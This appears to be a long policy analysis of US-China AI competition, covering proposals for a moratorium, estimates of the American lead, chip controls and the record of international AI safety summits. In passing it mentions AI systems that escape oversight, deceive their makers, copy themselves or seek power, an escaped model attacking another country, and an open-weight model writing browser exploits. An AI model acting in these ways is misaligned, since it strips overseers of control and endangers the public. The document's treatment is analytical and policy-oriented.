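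If China understands the stakes, it won't wait to be disarmed. It might attack American data centres or chip factories while it still could, judging a limited war less bad than permanent defeat. The United States could avoid that risk if China didn't grasp what was coming, but that contradicts the assumptions. It could also avoid the risk if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for such a large project, or if China believed it could win the race itself, which would mean that an American victory is far from certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips.

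Katzke and Futerman then consider what happens if nobody attacks. They argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But people would also be most likely to lose control of the AI during a sudden jump, because they would have almost no time to adapt their safeguards. And if the AI could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it too.

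Even if the AI obeyed its owners, the company or agency controlling it would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in its own country, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. But the threshold is low because they set the reward for joint restraint so high. They also describe a case in which racing makes sense. If Washington saw a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20% chance that China would build one if America didn't, Washington would build it. Their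 argument gives both countries a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make holding back alone any safer.

The argument works well against Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins", but less well against Anthropic's view, which is that the contest will be long and small leads will grow. Katzke and Futerman reply that a slow build-up would give the losing side plenty of warning to interfere, and that the leader's discoveries would spread abroad. Anthropic could answer that better security and chip controls are meant to stop that spread.

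Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful about a treaty because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary civilian AI. This seems less likely now than it did in 2024. The leading companies are pursuing superintelligence by improving the models they sell, so a ban on superintelligence would also restrict their commercial models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

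### Whether a close race favours a truce

In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 convinced many Americans that China had nearly caught up and that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent ten miles back, might reasonably run, but two runners on the same starting line should agree to call off the race.

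Whether a country should prefer a truce to a race depends on its chance of winning and on what it would gain or lose. Suppose, for illustration, that dominating the other country is worth 1, being dominated is worth −3, and a truce is worth 0. A country should then race only if its chance of winning is above 75%. The two countries can't both have odds that good, so at least one should always want a truce. But a country with an 80% chance should refuse one, and two overconfident governments might each believe they have that chance.

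Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that each step ahead may be worth more than the last. They accept that this would give a country with a clear lead a reason to press on. But they argue that a little extra effort gains a country the least when the two are level, and that the other country can match that effort.

Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. This may be partly right, because a large lead gives Washington more to bargain with, though it also makes Washington less inclined to seek a deal.

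Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory rather than a slowdown. It would have an American and a Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would share its profits and control equally. Both would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would be tempted to use one before the other caught up. For this to work, the laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others, which means advancing at least as fast as they did unless the two governments also restrained them.

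### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, released the statement on October 22, 2025. In its newsletter that month, the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, and a later count reached 71,390.

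The signatories included Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Yaqin (Ya-Qin Zhang), a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Their signatures are good evidence that the fear of superintelligence isn't only American, but weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views. Yao has some standing in policy circles, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists him among the prominent figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, alongside a former vice foreign minister and an adviser to the State Council. Beijing seems willing to let such people call for a ban in public, but it hasn't adopted their position.

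The statement is also much easier to sign than a treaty. It doesn't specify which training runs would have to stop, who would stop them, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. The MIRI draft answers most of those questions, and a government could object to any of the answers.

### Starting with shared dangers

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Knight and Singer want the two countries to cooperate on safety while they go on competing. They say this "does not mean slowing down innovation". They want Washington and Beijing to share how they look for dangers but not what they find.

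One of Knight and Singer's examples is a test of whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. Researchers with different levels of skill work in a secure laboratory on a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, some with help from the AI and some with only published literature. The two countries could compare notes on laboratory security and on choosing the harmless task, but they would keep the prompts that got the model to help to themselves. Knight and Singer would similarly have the countries discuss filters and usage restrictions that work from outside a model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings.

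Supporters of joint restraint find encouragement in the case of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. The case shows that Chinese rules can move towards foreign ones after a scandal. But edited babies offered no military advantage, so Beijing gave up much less than it would by restraining AI.

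Scientists from both countries have been talking longer than their governments have. Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in England in October 2023. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists four more meetings, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

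The Beijing meeting went furthest towards setting limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed lines that AI development should never cross, and compared the task with the coordination that helped avert nuclear war. The lines rule out AI that can copy or improve itself without human control, seek power or deceive its makers. The scientists then presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a follow-up proposal that would require developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross the lines.

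Enthusiasm in 2024 did not lead to limits, and neither government halted development even after China's safety framework noted signs of recursive self-improvement in September 2026.

At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists concentrated on criminals and terrorists. The full statement, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that within a year people with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states once had. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a legal compact instead of voluntary promises. This would be a slowdown, though a very mild one. Each country could see the benefit without trusting the other's intentions,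 because a gang that used a Chinese model to shut down hospitals could attack either country.

### Deciding what rivals can share

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and worked on the question of how much AI developers can safely share. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers gain by sharing even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but share safety information because a crash is bad for both. For AI, the paper suggests sharing thresholds for unacceptable risk, standards for managing risk, some evaluations, and some ways of verifying that others are keeping their commitments.

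Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this principle, at least outside "areas of sensitive intellectual property". It adds a section on preparing society for accidents and misuse, because prevention has fallen short. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from the American laboratories, all in a personal capacity.

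Rivals can sometimes cooperate on one part of a subject but not another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), on which the Singapore group drew, weighs four risks of working with a rival across four areas of safety research. One worry is that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons would reveal secrets about the weapons. Two governments could therefore agree that both should run such tests but be unable to share the questions.

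The research that is easiest to share may also do the least to prevent loss of control. Filters and identity checks help keep criminals from misusing a model, but to find out whether a model is hiding its aims, researchers may need to study its inner workings, which Knight and Singer would exclude from sharing.

### Small concessions and two Cold War precedents

Even a small agreement requires one side to go first, and in the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond with a concession of its own choosing. It then carries out the concession publicly and on schedule, even if the other hasn't promised anything. If the rival responds, the next concession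 can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first country resists just enough to restore the balance and tries again later. No single step should leave the first country unable to defend itself.

President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back too. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. They had already been negotiating for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened their leaders, so we can't tell how much his announcement contributed.

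Washington might announce that American AI companies will notify Beijing of their largest training runs for six months, and invite China to reciprocate. Yoder and Haynes's model suggests that a concession this small wouldn't prove much about American intentions, because a hostile government could make the same concession without giving up much. Osgood's solution is a series of concessions, each requiring a slightly greater sacrifice than the one before.

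The missile crisis also led to the hotline. Messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive and decode, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when Washington explained why its warships in the Mediterranean were moving.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, stop simulating attacks on each other, signal what they were doing, and meet every year to go over complaints. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

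These are good models for avoiding accidents, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles the hotline. But captains could see whether the other navy was keeping the rules, and neither government can see into the other's laboratories. The two states also commanded their own ships, whereas private companies run most frontier models, and a government may not hear of an incident until long after it happens.

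Reporting an incident may also put a government at a disadvantage. When two ships collide, both navies know, but a government that reports an escaped model reveals to its rival what the model can do and how its developer failed to contain it. The government has more reason to report the escape if the model is already attacking the other country, but by then the warning may be late.

A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials tend to regard such calls as most useful in a crisis, but Beijing has sometimes refused contact to show its displeasure.

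### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a halt is that, as of early December 2026, neither government had asked for one. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist. They believe leaders would find it if they understood the danger, but Trump has heard the warnings and dismissed them. They argue more convincingly that governments may change their minds suddenly, perhaps after an accident, and should have a draft treaty ready. They also warn that delay makes a treaty harder, because chips spread and training a dangerous model takes less compute each year.

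The MIRI team sketches a gradual route to its treaty. The United States and China would start by declaring that they won't be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Later they would give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, along with advance notice of the largest training runs. Supporters of a halt and supporters of only modest cooperation could therefore back many of the same first steps.

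Those steps might also become a substitute for limits. Leaders could announce a hotline, claim to have dealt with AI safety and carry on racing. The Cold War partly supports this worry. The hotline didn't limit missiles, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and its peak in 1986. The naval agreement didn't limit the number of ships either. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic arms the day after the naval agreement. Small agreements evidently don't rule out larger ones, but it's much less clear that they lead to them.

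Advance notice of training runs and joint work on verification would help a later pause more than a general statement about keeping humans in control. Advance notice would give each government practice in declaring what a pause would cover, and the joint work would build tools that inspectors need. Diplomats who wanted to keep a pause possible could start with these two steps, even if they were harder to negotiate than a general statement.

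Shared safety research has a different drawback in that it may speed up AI. An AI model that reliably follows instructions is safer, but also easier to sell and more useful for building the next model. Singapore AISI presents this as an advantage. It says that worries about reliability are holding back the use of AI agents, so progress on safety is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a modest reduction in risk can lead states to use a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

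Sharing safety work with both countries arguably leaves the gap between them much as it was. That should reassure an official who worries about losing the lead, but not someone who wants AI as a whole to slow down. That person has more reason to share work that does little to improve a model, such as agreed danger thresholds, incident reports and verification methods. Sharing research that makes AI agents more dependable is harder to justify without some limit on how fast companies build the next ones.

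## How large the lead is and what a delay would cost

A country that pauses AI development alone will lose a small lead sooner than a large one. In early December 2026, the most recent general estimate put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available models. Most estimates of the gap in hacking ability were longer, and American companies' unreleased models may have been even further ahead.

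### Measuring the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a closed model (one that customers can use only through its developer) first scored as high. It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading model on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points.

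The size of the lead depends on which release date is used. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, the gap was 64 days, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and counting from that day, the gap was 52 days. The October date is a better guide to what Chinese laboratories can do, though the November date matters for what criminals can download.

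Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a longer gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 16, 2026), Barry reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

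The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates.

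| Date | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because open-weight models are further behind on some tasks than on others, and a general index averages across them. Another reason is that Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure a week before K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. That makes the cybersecurity gap about four or five months, so the release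 of K3.1 Pro explains only part of the difference between Epoch AI's figure and Raschka's.

General indexes may also overstate the performance of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and public questions can end up in training data by accident. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

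All of these researchers compared open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair substitute for comparing the countries, but a Chinese company could have a better closed model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind American closed models on Raschka's measure, so a gap between open and closed models isn't necessarily a gap between countries. Amodei compares the countries directly, but his "rarely more than 6-12 months" describes the most the lead usually reaches, so it's compatible with a lead of three months.

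### Unreleased models

Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders rarely know how long a company had a model before releasing it. If an American company finishes a model four months before release and a Chinese company finishes one a month before release, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. If the two waits were reversed, the real gap would be zero.

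The United States probably has the advantage in unreleased models at the moment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of improvement. That explanation no longer fits once the chart includes the company's unreleased models. But there is no comparable chart for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

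If American companies slow down by holding finished models back for longer, Chinese models will appear to catch up on every public index, even if the laboratories are as far apart as before. Officials in Washington could mistake this for a shrinking lead and end the slowdown for no good reason.

### The cost of a six-week stop

If the United States stopped all AI development for six weeks while China continued at full speed, a three-month (13-week) US lead would shrink to seven weeks, a loss of nearly half. The table compares this with a longer stop and with longer leads.

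| American lead at the start | After a six-week stop | After a six-month stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 weeks left | China 3 months ahead |
| 6.5 months | 22 weeks left | 2 weeks left |
| 12 months | 46 weeks left | 6 months left |

The United States could stop for six weeks and keep its lead under every estimate in the table. A six-month stop would put it three months behind China if its lead is three months, but it could just about avoid falling behind if the cybersecurity estimate is closer to the truth. People who disagree about a six-month pause may therefore do so because they trust different benchmarks.

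The stop costs less if Chinese companies get part of their speed from copying American models. But they wouldn't slow down at once, because the existing American models would still be there to copy. They would slow as they ran out of things to learn from them. Suppose that copying provides half of China's speed at the start, and that this half shrinks in proportion to the gap. With the American speed as 1 and the gap in weeks, China's speed is

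0.5 + 0.5 × (gap ÷ 13)

With these numbers, the United States loses 5.4 weeks of its lead during a six-week stop, compared with 6 if China didn't copy at all. Even if China did nothing but copy, the loss would be 4.8 weeks. Copying would make more difference in a longer stop, where China would need 18 weeks to draw level instead of 13. When the United States restarts after six weeks, China is moving more slowly than before the stop, so the United States regains half of the lost ground in about 18 weeks. Without copying, the six-week loss would be permanent.

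A shorter lead also gives defenders less warning. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers can download something as good. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users of the Firefox browser. It built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer, for about $1,000 for each of six Firefox versions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had helped Firefox's developers fix bugs about half a year earlier. During a stop, the developers would wait longer for the next such tool while open-weight models kept improving.

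### How much Chinese laboratories copy

American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) also mentions action by three US security agencies and OpenAI's first public report on its own countermeasures. At about the same time, Chinese developers went more than two months after the July release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with only smaller, cheaper models, and some observers concluded that the defences had taken away their means of making progress.

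Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. In October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. 佘 calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The usual theory is that copying can help a follower catch up but not take the lead, yet K3.1 Pro had passed three American flagships on at least one measure. Moonshot says the earlier jump to K3 came from its own inventions, including a new training algorithm and a new mix of attention methods (attention is how a model relates the words in a text to one another).

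K3.1 Pro is good evidence that Chinese companies can keep advancing for some months when copying gets harder. It's weaker evidence that copying never mattered much, because Moonshot could have collected outputs from American models before the defences improved, and it isn't a neutral source on its own inventions.

If Chinese labs gain only a little from copying American models, an American stop would shorten the lead by nearly the length of the stop, and blocking distillation would do little to preserve it.

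### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay was much narrower than the stop in the example, because the company held back one pretraining run and continued its other research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect and found that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length and about 3% of a 93-day lead. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

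The effect is so small because pretraining a large model is only one part of making AI more capable. While the run is delayed, researchers can test ideas on smaller models, train existing models further and perhaps use some of the computers that the large run would have occupied. They can then apply what they learned to the large run when it starts.

Lifland compares the delay with a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei has proposed a compulsory one of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's median estimates for both are much larger.

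| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait achieves more than a six-week one because it applies again to each new model and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The figures come from forecasters who favour a pause and who assume that companies keep to the rule throughout. For the longer wait, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The range of plausible results around each median is wide.

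Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that slowing AI substantially would use up much of the American lead. Anthropic's delay barely reduced that lead because it hardly slowed AI down. If every American company adopted the longer waiting period and China didn't slow, the two-month delay would use up most of a three-month lead, and the delay to the later milestone would be longer than the lead.

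Anthropic's security engineers still got the full six weeks of the delay to improve the protection of the model's parameters, which is best done before the parameters exist. But launching six weeks late can lose a company customers, even when the underlying research has barely slowed.

### What chips contribute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington restricted those too. Trump eased the restrictions in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed new restrictions on chips and on Chinese customers' remote access to data centres abroad, AsiaOne reported. Amodei wants Congress to go further and, according to Mowshowitz, supports the MATCH, AI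 Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

About 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Bogaart and colleagues. New computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, a country's effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year. By this rough calculation, a country with a seventh of the chips and equally good methods should be about a year behind.

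China's best models are closer to America's than its share of computing power would suggest. Copying may be part of the reason. Chinese companies also rent computers in other countries, which counts by location miss, and use smuggled chips that may not appear in any count. American computing power is divided among several competing companies, and much of it serves customers instead of training models. Chinese engineers may also be good at working with less.

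Supporters of the controls can argue that without them there would be no gap. The shortage of flagship Chinese models in the autumn fits this view, and 佘 acknowledges that Chinese companies are at a disadvantage in compute and money. Critics can point to Raschka's figures for how far leading Chinese models lagged when their parameters came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in the summer of 2026, and K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. If the controls were meant to widen the lead, they don't seem to have done so.

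But three models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the controls changed over those two years. Washington loosened them for the H200 while the gap was narrowing, so a supporter of the controls could blame the loosening. The evidence best fits a modest effect. The controls probably keep China somewhat further behind than it would otherwise be, but they have produced far less than the year's lead that the hardware figures suggest. The November restrictions were too recent to affect any model available in early December. If remote access was as important to Alibaba and ByteDance as the *Financial Times* reported, the effect of those restrictions should appear in the two companies' models during 2027.

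Chips may also matter more as AI does more of the research. A laboratory then needs them to run thousands of AI researchers as well as to train the next model, and clever engineering is less able to make up for a shortage.

### When each month is worth more

The best public evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration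 to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included other developers' models, they got 1.4, which might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. An AI that improves quickly at tasks with clear answers may also improve more slowly at messier work.

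If progress really has doubled in speed, a three-month lead now represents as much improvement as a six-month lead did before. If Chinese laboratories speed up by the same amount three months later, they stay three months behind, but the difference in ability between the two countries' best models doubles. If they don't speed up, the gap in months also grows, by half a month every month, so a three-month lead becomes six months after half a year.

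Raschka's figures don't show the gap widening this way, since K3.1 Pro came out closer to the frontier than K3 had. Perhaps Chinese laboratories are accelerating too, or the American gains are still mostly in unreleased models, or the true figure is closer to 1.4 than to 2.

When progress is faster, the leader loses more by stopping, because each week of lead is worth more. A stop also does more for safety, because each week of it holds back twice as much new capability while researchers catch up. The same finding can therefore strengthen both Johnson's opposition to a moratorium and Lifland's support for one.

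Neither of them can examine most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative because it contained confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the unredacted version.

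## What the international summits have and have not agreed

Neither government is likely to slow AI down unless it expects the other to do the same. Since 2023 both have sent officials to international meetings where they could have begun promising to slow down. By early December 2026 they had endorsed several joint texts on AI safety, but none that would slow, pause or cap AI development. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

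| Text | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Use military AI responsibly |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together and write national policies |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Yes | No invitation | Work with companies on testing new models |
| UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Led it | Supported it | Use AI safely for development |
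| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Yes | No invitation | Cooperate on safety through national institutes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Yes | Attended but didn't join | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 11 companies by February 2025 | 3 companies by February 2025 | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high |
| UN resolution on AI capacity, July 2024 | Supported it | Led it | Help poorer countries to build and use AI |
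| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | Keep humans in control, including of nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Yes | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| Principles on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Spread the benefits of AI |

### Bletchley names the danger

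Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), in which they warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI might not do what people want.

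The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each write their own policies for dealing with them, "recognising our approaches may differ". They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and control dangerous abilities, but didn't oblige them to do anything. They set no thresholds, arranged no inspections and fixed no dates except for a plan to meet again in 2024, so a government could have adopted almost any AI policy without breaking its commitments.

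Still, China had signed a Western-led text on catastrophic risk only weeks after Xi objected to exclusive groups of countries in his Global AI Governance Initiative. It had reason to object again on the second day, when the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and divisions to discuss how governments could help test new models. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement from that meeting, lists neither China nor any Chinese company among the participants. China's absence is understandable, because testing a model can reveal what it is able to do, but it meant that the two leading countries got no practice in the kind of cooperation that a pause would need.

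### Seoul's three agreements

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced three main agreements, and China's position is easy to misread unless they are considered separately.

National leaders met online on May 21. The participants in *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) were the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the American think tank CSIS, the organisers had reused the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day. China therefore didn't refuse to sign the leaders' declaration. The leaders also attached a plan to cooperate on safety science, which South Korea's presidential office published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The network of government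 safety institutes that grew out of this plan started work in November 2024, again without China.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU described two ways a model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

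The United States joined this statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that Chinese officials attended the meeting but did not join the agreement.

Beijing can't have disagreed much about the dangers, because four months later the first edition of TC260's safety framework warned that a future AI might copy itself and seek power. The process may have been the bigger problem. The ministers wanted to work through national AI safety institutes, which China didn't yet have, and most of the work on those institutes had happened in meetings China wasn't invited to. This is a guess, but it fits China's demand for rules that all countries help to write.

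### What companies promised

The third Seoul agreement is the closest any summit has come to a pause. Sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework saying how they assess severe risks and what level of risk they would find intolerable. In the extreme case, as the UK government summarised it, they would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

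The companies promised to stop under certain conditions, and the promise covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and faces no penalty for getting this wrong. The promise also does not address what competitors will do in the meantime.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that China's MiniMax and 01.ai had joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That brought the total to 20, a figure Longterm Wiki also gives. The UK government last added names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) on February 7, 2025. The list did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which make some of China's strongest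 models. DeepSeek and Alibaba had signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments two months earlier.

### Whether they kept their promises

The easiest promise to check is that the companies would publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, which collects these frameworks, counted 12 companies that had one in March 2025. All 12 were on the Seoul list, and nine were American and none Chinese.

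Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring the commitments. Both sides could make a case because the companies had promised to be transparent without agreeing exactly what to publish and when.

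The promise not to develop a dangerous model has come under more pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, partly because stopping alone seemed to do little good while others carried on. Both companies had run into the problem that worries governments, which is that promising to stop whatever the others do means accepting the worst outcome in the payoff table.

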